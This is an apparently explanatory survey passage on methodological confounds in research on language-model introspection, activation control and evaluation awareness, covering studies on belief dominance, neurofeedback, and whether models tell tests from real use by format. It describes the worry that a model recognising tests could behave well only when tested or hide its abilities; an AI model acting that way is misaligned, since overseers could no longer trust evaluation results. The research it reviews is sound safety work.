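*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) used labels that are harder to guess from a sentence. The researchers gave models questions together with a false claim, such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, Infiniti QX was manufactured by Fiat." The model has learned in training that the answer is Nissan, so it has two candidate answers. The researchers wanted to measure how strongly each was present in the activations while the model reasoned.

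Their measure, belief dominance, works by turning activations back into text. The researchers take the activations for one token at one layer and insert them into a separate run of the model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then starts writing about Fiat, those activations count as encoding Fiat. The score is the share of activations that pass this check:

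BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| × L)) × Σᵢ Σ_ℓ ψ(hᵢ^ℓ, b)

Here g is the generated text, |g| is its length in tokens, L is the number of layers and b is the candidate answer. ψ is 1 if the candidate's name appears when the model continues from the activations at token i and layer ℓ, and 0 otherwise. A 50-token passage in an 80-layer model has 4,000 token-layer combinations, so if the name appears for 1,000 of them, the score is 0.25.

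Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted these scores into low, middle and high. They showed each model 30 labelled questions, ten for each label, and asked it to label others. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemma-3-27B was right on 48% of the labels for its own answer and 42% for the suggested one. Llama-3.3-70B was right on 46% and 54%, respectively.

Singh and colleagues then tried to predict the same labels from names alone. One classifier used the embeddings of the question's subject and the suggested answer, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat". The other used the true answer and the suggested one. Neither received the question, the supposed source of the claim or any sign that two answers conflicted.

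| What made the prediction | Llama: own answer | Llama: suggested answer | Gemma: own answer | Gemma: suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 42% | 57% | 42% | 57% |
| The model, after 30 demonstrations | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier with subject and suggested answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier with true and suggested answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

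At least one classifier beat the model in every column, and for suggested answers, always guessing the most common label would have beaten the models too. But the models had seen equally many demonstrations of each label, so the demonstrations didn't show which label was most common in the test. When Singh and colleagues balanced the test items, the models scored between 39% and 47% and the classifiers between 48% and 54%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers detect how common a name is, since models tend to learn more about things that their training text mentions often.

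This comparison is less fair than the one with principal components, because the classifiers trained on 450 questions while the models had only 30 in their prompts. The table therefore shows that the names contain enough information to match the models' performance, but not that a learner could extract it from 30 examples. Training the classifiers on the same 30 would test whether one could.

Some of the evidence from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues is also hard to explain by names alone. They asked each model to predict labels computed from the other model's activations, using 356 cases in which the two models' scores diverged. Each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. If one set of labels had been easier, both models should have done better on that set. The result suggests that each model used something specific to itself, though not necessarily a reading of its activations.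 For example, Llama may know some facts better than Gemma does, and this could influence both its belief dominance and its guesses about that dominance.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also changed a model's activations while leaving the text alone. After they added activations that encoded the suggested answer, Gemma rated that answer's dominance as "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Across both models, the predicted labels (which run from 1 to 3) moved by an average of 0.52 in the expected direction. Adding activations for an unrelated name moved them by only 0.09. A model relying on the text alone would not have changed its answers. But the researchers acknowledge that they chose what to add with the same measure that defines the labels, and that the model might have reacted to the added content as it would to any other content. A prompt that mentioned Fiat more often might have a similar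 effect.

### What privileged access requires

These arguments rely on the idea of privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders don't have. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the example of hunger, which you can recognise without looking at yourself but other people have to infer from what you say and do. For a language model to have privileged access to a quantity, they require that an observer who has only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover the quantity, and that the model can, because its internal states encode it.

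An experiment by Song and colleagues in 2025, which Aoki and colleagues describe, shows why the first condition matters. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Models can sometimes report whether theirs is high or low, but Song and colleagues found that the reports followed the style of the text rather than the setting. A model usually reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence. A different model could make the same inference from the same text.

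Singh and colleagues think privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Everything a language model does depends on its activations. When a model classifies a review as positive, its answer depends on an internal representation of the review's sentiment, yet nobody calls this introspection. They reserve the word for a second process that is about the model's own processing. This second process should be able to fail separately, for example when the model answers correctly but its confidence is badly wrong. On this definition, no set of labelled examples could demonstrate introspection, however well the experimenters controlled for cues, because the evidence would have to come from inside the model. On a looser definition, a test can still be informative if it rules out the text as the source of the model's answers.

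A similar doubt affects experiments without demonstrations. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude models could sometimes detect when an experimenter had added a concept's activations to their own (an "injected thought"). Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B. But these models also reported an injected thought when the researchers had only written instructions such as "You are obsessed with" a certain word. When the researchers added prompt manipulation as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell it from injection, so the models may have detected only that something was unusual.

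### From reporting activations to changing them

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could change their activations on request. After the demonstrations, they told the model to imitate sentences with one of the two labels. In one version the model wrote its own sentence, and in the other the researchers supplied it. They compared the activation scores under the two instructions using Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. The scores moved in the requested direction in both versions, but much less when the researchers supplied the sentence.

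Aoki and colleagues argue that the first version shows little about internal control. If the demonstrations with label 1 describe kind acts, the model can write another sentence about kindness, and a morality probe will score it accordingly. They have a similar doubt about the second version. The demonstrations may lead the model to prepare its own kind sentence, and traces of that preparation could remain in its activations while it processes the supplied text.

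Their redesign, in-context neurofeedback, removes the demonstrations altogether. The model has to repeat one fixed sentence over 50 turns, and after each turn it sees a score from 0 to 100, which it must try to maximise. It isn't told what the score measures. A probe for sentiment, morality or truth computes the score from the activations, and the researchers compared three kinds of feedback:

- The score rises with the probe's estimated probability of label 1, such as "positive".
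- The score is 100 minus that number, so it rewards the opposite label.
- The score is random.

A model that controlled its activations would push the probe's output up under the first kind of feedback and down under the second. For sentiment at the middle layer, the output drifted upwards under all three conditions. Researchers who tested only the first condition could have mistaken this drift for successful control.

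Aoki and colleagues tested four models on three datasets at five depths, and measured both the probe's output and the model's own answer about the sentence. Of the 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction after correction for the number of tests. Qwen3-8B differed significantly in this way in 19 of its 30 comparisons, and the larger Qwen3-32B in only 6 of 30. All the effects were small, with the two averages less than half a standard deviation apart.

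The researchers reasonably conclude that the models showed no reliable control, but 45 significant results are too many to read as evidence of no control at all. The task is also very hard, because the model gets one number per turn and can't try out different sentences. Aoki and colleagues note that success would show an ability to control privileged states, but failure wouldn't rule it out.

### Letting another model write

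Aoki and colleagues changed several things at once, so their weak results don't prove that Li and colleagues' stronger results came from the text. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (October 2026), Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues tested this directly by separating the model that writes the sentences (the writer) from the model whose activations determine the score (the subject). The writer sees the score after each sentence and tries to raise or lower it. Each scored sentence is an example for the next one.

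A subject's score could move in the requested direction for any of three reasons, and the researchers designed two experiments to separate them.

| Possible explanation | Could it work with an outside writer? | Could it work with a fixed sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| The writer learns from the conversation which sentences score well | yes | no |
| The subject chooses its sentences by consulting its own activations | no | no |
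| The subject changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it | yes | yes |

The first experiment used five models: Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Each served as writer for all five subjects, including itself. If access to its own activations helps a model choose sentences, the model should move its own score further than another equally skilled model could.

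Baldelli and colleagues used 42 different scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. Six came from probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness. Twelve used random directions among the less prominent principal components, and another 12 used the part of the activations that a separate language model could not predict from the sentence. The last 12 measured how the activations change from one token to the next, such as how sharply their path turns. They rescaled every score so that a typical sentence scored 50 and all but the most extreme fell within a range of 100 points.

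Scores can drift over a long conversation for reasons unrelated to feedback, so each session with real feedback had a matching session with random scores. For example, when the goal is to raise the score, it might end at 58 with real feedback and 52 with random feedback, a difference of 6. When the goal is to lower it, it might end at 47 and 51, a difference of −4. The measure of control would then be 6 − (−4) = 10 points. Any effect of real feedback that is the same for both goals cancels out. The experiment had 168,000 sessions, covering 25 pairs of models, 42 scores, 20 opening sentences, two goals, two versions of the instructions (with and without an explanation of the score), and both real and random feedback.

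To decide how far a model should move its own score without special access, Baldelli and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the 20 pairs in which writer and subject differed:

expected effect = m + a_W + b_S

Here m is the average effect, a_W is how much better or worse than average the writer is, and b_S is how easily the subject's scores move. With invented values of 5, 12 and 2, the expected effect is 19 points. If that model moved its own score by 20 points, privileged access could account for only one of them.

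After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points, Qwen3.5-27B by 11, and the other three models by no more than one. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other subjects' scores by similar amounts, and no model moved its own scores significantly further than the formula predicted. Gemma and Qwen were good at finding out which sentences scored well, whoever the subject was. In one session, Qwen went from a sentence about an ancient library, which scored 78, to one about a mysterious artifact, which scored 21. The model writing the sentences can learn a lot from 20 such results, even when the score has no obvious meaning.

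The pairs with weak writers are also evidence against a strong form of the third explanation. If Gemma and Qwen had greatly altered how they processed sentences, their scores should have changed even when Mistral or OLMo was the writer, but the scores did not change.

### What remains when the sentence is fixed

In the second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues fixed the sentence, as Aoki and colleagues had done, and inserted it directly as the model's reply for 30 turns, so the writer's choice of words could no longer matter. They tested ten models with 40 sentences and the same 42 scores.

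The gap between the scores when a model was trying to raise them and when it was trying to lower them was largest for Qwen3.5-27B, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. For seven other models, the gap stayed within 0.2 points of zero. In the two Qwen models, it appeared within a few turns and lasted, whether or not the instructions explained the score. Gemma's result is the weakest of the three because the gap appeared only near the end, and only when the instructions explained the score.

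These shifts are about a tenth the size of those in free writing, which suggests that most of the earlier movement came from the choice of sentences. Sentence choice can't explain the remaining effect, because the sentence was the same under both goals. Steady and random scores might affect a model differently depending on whether its goal is high or low numbers. Baldelli and colleagues can't exclude this, but it seems unlikely to account for the whole effect. Many of the 42 scores used arbitrary directions, and a general reaction to the feedback should have pushed some of them the wrong way. The two Qwen models probably have a slight ability to change their activations in response to feedback. The experiment did not test whether they can also report those activations.

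## Do models know they are being tested, or recognise the format of a test?

In the tests of authorship and internal states, demonstrations mattered because a model could learn from them how to answer. When the question is whether a conversation is a test, demonstrations are also evidence that it is one, because benchmarks often begin with five solved questions in the same layout and people who ask a chatbot for help rarely do. This evidence isn't conclusive, since companies also put solved examples in the prompts of real products.

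Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use (deployment). It worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, or hide what it can do. Its test results would then be a poor guide to how it treats real users.

Researchers don't yet seem to have isolated the effect of demonstrations on this ability. Their experiments vary prompt format more broadly, mainly by adding or removing multiple-choice options and other fixed layouts. The results apply to demonstrations only to the extent that they are part of a benchmark's format.

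### Asking whether a transcript is a test

The usual method comes from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed a model the transcript of a conversation and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the study used nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the best AUROC was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The best AUROC was higher, at 0.95, for transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

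When a model answers this kind of question without first seeing labelled transcripts, it can't learn the distinction from them, but it can still use any feature that happens to differ between the two kinds of transcript.

*Do models know when they are being evaluated?* (Pimpale, Giles and colleagues, 2025), an interim report from the same team, looked at what those features might be. Three of the researchers rated how real each of 198 prompts and transcripts seemed. The team then asked models about the same items in 162 wordings and used a regression to find which features predicted the models' judgements. In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, while typos suggested real use. In agent transcripts, placeholder file names such as "foo/bar.py" suggested a test, and a user who changed the requirements midway suggested real use. Solved examples are not among the features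 the report discusses.

One of their results shows how a dataset can introduce a cue by accident. A formal system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) made agent transcripts seem more real but had the opposite effect in chats. The researchers had made their "real" agent transcripts themselves with the coding tool Aider, and formality happened to distinguish these from the others.

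Asking the question also creates a cue, since people are more likely to ask whether something is a test when it is one. Li and colleagues chose AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores, so it wouldn't change if the question raised every score by the same amount. But they acknowledge that the question might affect ambiguous conversations more than obvious tests.

In a comment on the interim report, Fabien Roger described asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether prompts were real or tests, using a random sample of 100 from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. The model called 94 real on all three attempts, and the other six looked as though they might have been internal tests. When the question was worded differently, the model mistook many more real prompts for tests. The check suggests that a model can recognise ordinary coding work as real, but it can't show how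 many tests the model would miss.

### Who wrote the transcript

EvalDetectBench updates the method with newer tests and more varied real conversations. Its 746 transcripts comprise 413 tests and 333 examples of real use. Li and colleagues wrote 20 versions of the question and used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best set of up to five for each model. Each answer counts as a vote, and the score is the share of votes for "test":

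P(eval) = (number of "test" votes) / (number of questions)

Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. None of the 12 is newer than March 2026, so today's models may well do better.

The replies in the real conversations came from many models, and this affected the scores. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations with replies from each of the six. Which model wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variance in P(eval). All six judges, including those from rival companies, rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most realistic.

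To check whether people simply bring more natural requests to Opus 4.5, the researchers kept only the user's first message and the first reply. With the original replies, the average P(eval) was 0.57 for Opus 4.5 and between 0.68 and 0.72 for the other five models. When they replaced each reply with one written by the judge itself, the messages sent to Opus 4.5 looked the most like tests, at 0.49, compared with 0.39 to 0.43 for the rest. The judges had evidently taken a style of reply as a sign of real use.

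Li and colleagues correct for this by adjusting the scores of the real conversations in four steps:

1. Group the conversations by the writer's model family and by type (chat or agent).
2. Express each score s as a distance from its group's average, in standard deviations: z = (s − μ_group) / σ_group.
3. Convert this to the scale of conversations written by the judge's own family: h = μ_own + σ_own × z.
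4. Mix a little of the result into the original score: s′ = 0.9s + 0.1h.

Say a conversation scores 0.8 in a group with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so z = 1. If the judge's own family has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, then h = 0.7 and the corrected score is 0.72 + 0.07 = 0.79.

The correction raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 for the six models with enough data. It also brought the results closer to those from conversations written only by the judge's own family, which avoid the problem. But much of the gain may come from the coarseness of the votes. With five questions, the possible scores are 0.2 apart, so a shift of about 0.01 can't move a conversation past one with a different score. It can only break ties, which count as half a success in AUROC. (The range of 0.76 to 0.89 is uncorrected.)

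### Swapping the formats

Transcripts that differ in format can produce a good score on their own. Suppose a model goes only by format. Let f_T be the share of tests that have a benchmark format, and f_R the share of real conversations that have one. In a random pair of one test and one real conversation, the test scores higher if only the test has the format, and the two tie if both have it or neither does. Counting each tie as half gives

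AUROC = ½ (1 + f_T − f_R)

If 60% of tests and 10% of real conversations have the benchmark format, a model that recognises only that format scores 0.75, close to the scores of the weakest models on EvalDetectBench. If the shares are equal, it scores 0.5. Finding out whether a model uses anything else requires tests in a casual format and real requests in a benchmark format.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such a set to examine probes. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the real requests were first messages to a chatbot. Another language model rewrote some of these requests as benchmark items, for example by making a question multiple-choice. The tests in a casual format were opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue.

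A standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, so format and context always varied together in its training data. A second probe, which Devbunova calls paired, was trained on all four groups. Both used activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as "evaluation".

| Prompts | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
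|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests, rewritten | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and ordinary requests, so length doesn't explain this. Formal language doesn't explain it either, because rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

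At first, some of the rewritten requests accidentally included an answer, and the standard probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as "evaluation". Once Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%. Solved examples in a few-shot prompt would not necessarily lower the figure in the same way, because the prompt still ends with an unsolved question and the probe used only the activations at the last token.

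The paired probe's 7.2% suggests that the activations contain information about context as well as format. But the probe's training and test prompts came from the same four groups, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. Its perfect score on MuTual makes this more likely, because it classified every isolated line of everyday dialogue as "evaluation", though such a line offers little evidence that anyone is testing a model.

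Devbunova's results also cast doubt on earlier claims about model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness grew steadily with size. If their probes were also sensitive to format, this trend may only show that larger models represent format more clearly.

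### What 37 models answered

Devbunova studied one model's activations. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied the answers of 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their first test used 500 chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues, and 24 of the models did better than chance. Qwen3-14B did best, with an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

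Nayan and colleagues then ran 32 of the configurations on Devbunova's prompts, in which format was no longer correlated with context. The table shows four that had done fairly well on the transcripts.

| Model | AUROC, chat transcripts | AUROC, formats swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 0.667 | 0.541 |
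| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

Gemma2-9B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct called nearly every prompt in benchmark format a test, so they were right about more than 90% of the tests but almost none of the real requests. Gemma3-1B-Instruct had the best score on these prompts, at only 0.622, although models of that size were close to chance on the transcripts. Across all the models, doing well on these prompts did not predict doing well on the transcripts.

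These scores are low partly because the data is difficult. The casual tests were again opening lines from MuTual, which a person would probably also struggle to recognise as tests. The errors on rewritten requests are more informative because they show directly that the models relied on format, although the rewriting also removed much of the evidence that a real person had asked.

### A signal that survives rewriting

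Nayan and colleagues argue that the models' activations contain a more robust signal than their answers do. Their main example is Gemma2-9B-Instruct on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark that tests, among other things, whether models can tell if they are in testing or deployment. When the researchers altered the prompts, the model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original prompts still separated the two classes in the altered ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

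But the alterations left the original format in place. One added a request to answer in a structured layout. Another prefaced the prompt with a statement that the assistant was an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user". A third added a paragraph about how training would change the AI. A probe that relied on the format of the original text could have kept working on these altered prompts.

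Accuracy fell, apparently because Gemma2-9B-Instruct treated the statement about testing as true. With the statement in front, the model's accuracy rose by 27.5 points on the testing prompts and fell by 57 points on the deployment prompts. The researchers marked its answers against the original labels, so answering in line with the statement counted as an error on the deployment prompts.

The swapped formats are a harder test of the signal. Probes on ten Gemma models reached above-chance AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 on this test, but each figure comes from the best of at least 25 layers, and choosing the best of so many scores tends to exaggerate the result. The averages across layers were 0.46 to 0.60.

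In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts that stated the context outright, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", rather than from benchmark formats. The difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt separated real chats from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. This is some evidence that benchmark prompts and explicit statements about evaluators have similar effects on a model's activations. MASK prompts differ from real chats in many ways, so the result doesn't show which feature of the prompts causes the similarity.

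When the six models answered MASK prompts, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness of a test, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the response would mention one. A response that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised the features of one.

### When is format legitimate evidence?

Real tests tend to have a certain format, so a model that uses format to identify them seems to be recognising tests in the ordinary way. A person who finds a sheet of numbered questions with four options each would also reasonably conclude that it is an exam. On this view, a model that mistakes Devbunova's rewritten requests for tests may still be able to tell tests from ordinary requests, just as a cashier who accepts a good forged banknote may still be able to tell money from plain paper.

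This objection is right about one claim that researchers make, but there is a second claim that it doesn't support:

- The model can tell tests from real use as they now occur.
- The model could still tell them apart if their formats matched.

For the first claim, format is legitimate evidence. The scores on EvalDetectBench support this claim, provided that the transcripts resemble the tests and conversations that models actually meet. This is the claim that matters for deciding whether to trust today's benchmark results, because a model that behaves differently in tests makes the results misleading even if it recognises only the layout. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports that changing how test-like prompts looked also changed behaviour. Refusals rose by 12.82%, and Claude 4.1 Opus became less deceptive.

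Which model wrote a transcript is not legitimate evidence in the same way. Claude's replies looked more real to the judges because of which models supplied the real conversations, and this effect would disappear if another company's model had supplied them. A cue is good evidence that models know they are being tested only if it separates tests from real use outside the researchers' own collection.

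Its value also depends on how common tests are. Take the earlier example, in which 60% of tests and 10% of real conversations have a benchmark format. If a share t of all conversations are tests, the probability that a conversation in this format is a test is

P(test | format) = 0.6t / (0.6t + 0.1(1 − t))

The probability that such a conversation is a test is 86% if half of all conversations are tests, but only 6% if one in a hundred is. A model that labelled every such conversation a test would have the same AUROC in both settings, but in the second its "test" labels would nearly always be wrong. That would matter if the model's behaviour depended on those labels.

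Evidence that models recognise tests by more than their format has to come from prompts whose format doesn't reveal whether they are tests. This matters to anyone who wants to make tests more realistic. If models rely only on format, changing the layout might be enough to stop them from recognising a test. It won't be enough if they also notice that the story is implausible or that nobody would need the answer.

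Larger models may rely more on evidence other than format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. Models with under 5 billion parameters cited formatting or artificial-looking details in 90–96% of their explanations. The two largest, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, did so in 60–66%, and more often recognised a particular benchmark or reasoned about why someone would ask. Such explanations can be unreliable, but Singh and Chaudhary also rewrote 200 prompts that the models had confidently called tests, making them sound like real use. This changed the models' verdicts in 39–60% of cases, so wording and layout had a large effect even on the bigger models.

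The difference between recognising a test's format and knowing that one is being tested is clearest when someone asks for help with a test question. A student who pastes in a multiple-choice question from an old exam is not testing the model, even though the question came from a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) allows for such cases in its instructions to the model that reads other models' reasoning. That model must record separately whether the reasoning treats the question as test-like and whether it infers that the user is testing the AI, without counting either as proof of the other.

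Li and colleagues found a similar split in GPT-5.4's answers about transcripts from two benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of office tasks. When asked whether the transcripts came from a benchmark or from production use, the model chose the benchmark at least 89% of the time. But when asked whether the motive was to get a practical task done or to measure the model, it almost always chose the practical task. A single score for evaluation awareness averages these conflicting answers together.

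Models also differ in what they treat as proof of a test. One of the office tasks, building a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, included the notice "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 called the task practical, reasoning that real work also gets reviewed. This was sensible but wrong, since the task came from a benchmark.

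The second claim has a limit, because if a test prompt and a real request were identical word for word, no model could tell them apart from the text, however well it understood testing. Failing on matched prompts counts against a model only if the prompts still contain evidence of their purpose that a careful reader could use, and some of Devbunova's prompts may not. The near-chance scores show that much of the models' success on the chat transcripts came from format, but they don't show how well the same models would do with better evidence.

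## Does leaving the examples out solve the problem?

The simplest response to the confound is to leave examples out of the prompt, as several self-recognition studies did. The model then can't copy the example answers, match an item to a labelled sample or learn a rule from the examples. But it may fail even if it can recognise the property, because no example shows what the test's author means. Other cues also remain, such as a text's quality when the model is asked who wrote it.

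### The case for zero-shot tests

When a claim is about what a model learned in training, an example in the prompt is a problem because the model may get its answer from the example instead. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) used zero-shot prompts for this reason, to evaluate "the knowledge that emerges through training" rather than what a model picks up from the prompt.

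Safety researchers have a more specific reason. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, worried about a model that passes a safety test the first time it meets one, because it read about the test in training and works out that it is now taking it. A test of this ability can't supply the relevant facts in the prompt. They therefore tested what they call out-of-context reasoning, in which a model has to use facts from its training that the prompt doesn't state. (One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose longer prompt for GPT-3 had drawn A Ray's objection on LessWrong the year before.)

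In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin AI replies in German", without any examples of the chatbots' replies. They then asked each model to answer a question as Pangolin would. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German, so the model had to use the description from its fine-tuning to reply in the right language.

Before fine-tuning, the largest GPT-3 scored 2% across the seven chatbots. Training on 300 copies of each description raised the score to 6% at most, which Berglund and colleagues attributed to scoring noise. Training on 300 paraphrases instead of copies raised it to 17%. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from different documents. The best model scored 9%.

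These scores are low, but 17% here is better evidence of remembered knowledge than 90% would be with a German reply in the prompt, because a model could copy the language of that reply. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 already knew how to answer in German, so the test shows that a model can connect a description with a skill it already has, but not that it can learn a new skill from a description.

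Later work asked whether models can describe behaviour they learned in training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices and then asked them, with no examples in the prompt, to describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models could answer "Risk-seeking". The same paper describes a follow-up by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights, such as counting a flat's rent twice as heavily as its size. The models could then report their weights accurately without observing their own choices. Random weights are a better test than "risk-seeking" because a model can't guess them from general knowledge.

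*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes the ability as unreliable in models that haven't been trained to report on themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced it with a very small addition to a model's weights and found that it was specific to the kind of task. They reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding a single fixed direction to the model's activations.

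That last result allows a less impressive explanation. A direction that makes risky options more likely might also make the word "risk-seeking" more likely, without the model using any information about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the opposite view, that the reports require privileged access. Leaving out the examples rules out the prompt as a source of the answer, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

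### What a zero-shot failure can hide

A model that does badly without examples may have misunderstood the question or the scale on which it should answer. In an early case, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models to judge their own answers. A model first answered a question, such as who the first US president was. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "True".

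Without examples, this probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. (A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it rates 70% likely to be true, about 70% are true.) With 20 examples, calibration improved, but how well the probability separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, improved much less. As in Guo and Yuan's experiments, a model can rank items well and still seem to give them all the same answer.

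The examples may also have helped in a way that has nothing to do with self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues drew them at random from the test itself, so their labels showed roughly how often the model's answers were right. One measure of the quality of such judgements is the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given to "True", and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. If 30% of its answers are right and it always gives 0.3, it scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, but its probabilities still don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is still 0.5. The small change in AUROC therefore suggests that the models mainly learned how to use the scale from the demonstrations, and that they had much of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones without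 them.

Examples can't fix every misunderstanding. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose it too rarely. Adding five or even 20 examples to the prompt didn't correct this. These models date from 2022, and today's are far more capable.

Comparisons with people raise a related problem, because people in experiments often get examples. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen pointed this out about a comparison on nested grammar (clauses inside other clauses). The people had been trained on the task and the models had not, so a gap between them could partly reflect the training. The same can happen in recognition tests. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) asked people whether a human or a machine had written a text. One group first practised on three texts, and after each guess they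 saw the correct answer and an explanation of the clues. A model given the same help would be taking a three-shot test. The researchers noted that pointing out particular features might also narrow what people looked for, and demonstrations pose much the same risk for models.

Withholding the answers may not make the conditions equal for people and models either. In a pilot for *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), some participants worked through 32 items with no feedback, and the researchers suspected that just seeing the items could help people infer the task. A person on the thirtieth item has seen 29 others, whereas a zero-shot model usually gets each item in a fresh prompt.

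### Do current models still need examples?

Much of the case for including examples dates from when models struggled to follow instructions. Researchers have recently checked whether it still holds, mostly on mathematics. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three models school-level word problems with and without worked solutions in the prompt. Some of the solutions came from the dataset, and others were the model's own correct answers to training problems. For prompts with examples, the table shows the best score obtained using between one and 16 examples.

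| Model | No examples | Dataset's solutions | Model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 74.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% |

Mathstral, which has special training in mathematical reasoning, lost almost ten points when the examples used the dataset's solutions but hardly any when they used its own. This suggests that having to imitate someone else's style caused most of the loss. Llama gained from examples, but it did slightly better, at 81.4%, with no examples and "Let's think step by step" added to its response. The examples seem to have helped Llama mainly by getting it to reason before answering.

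Scoring had a larger effect than any of this. With one example from the dataset, Qwen scored 3.0% when a script looked for the answer in the dataset's format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final answer as a number. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a scoring error that penalised prompts without examples instead. Common evaluation tools took the last number in a response as the answer, but models given no examples often put the answer in a box and then wrote more. When they scored the number in the box, prompts without examples did better than prompts with them.

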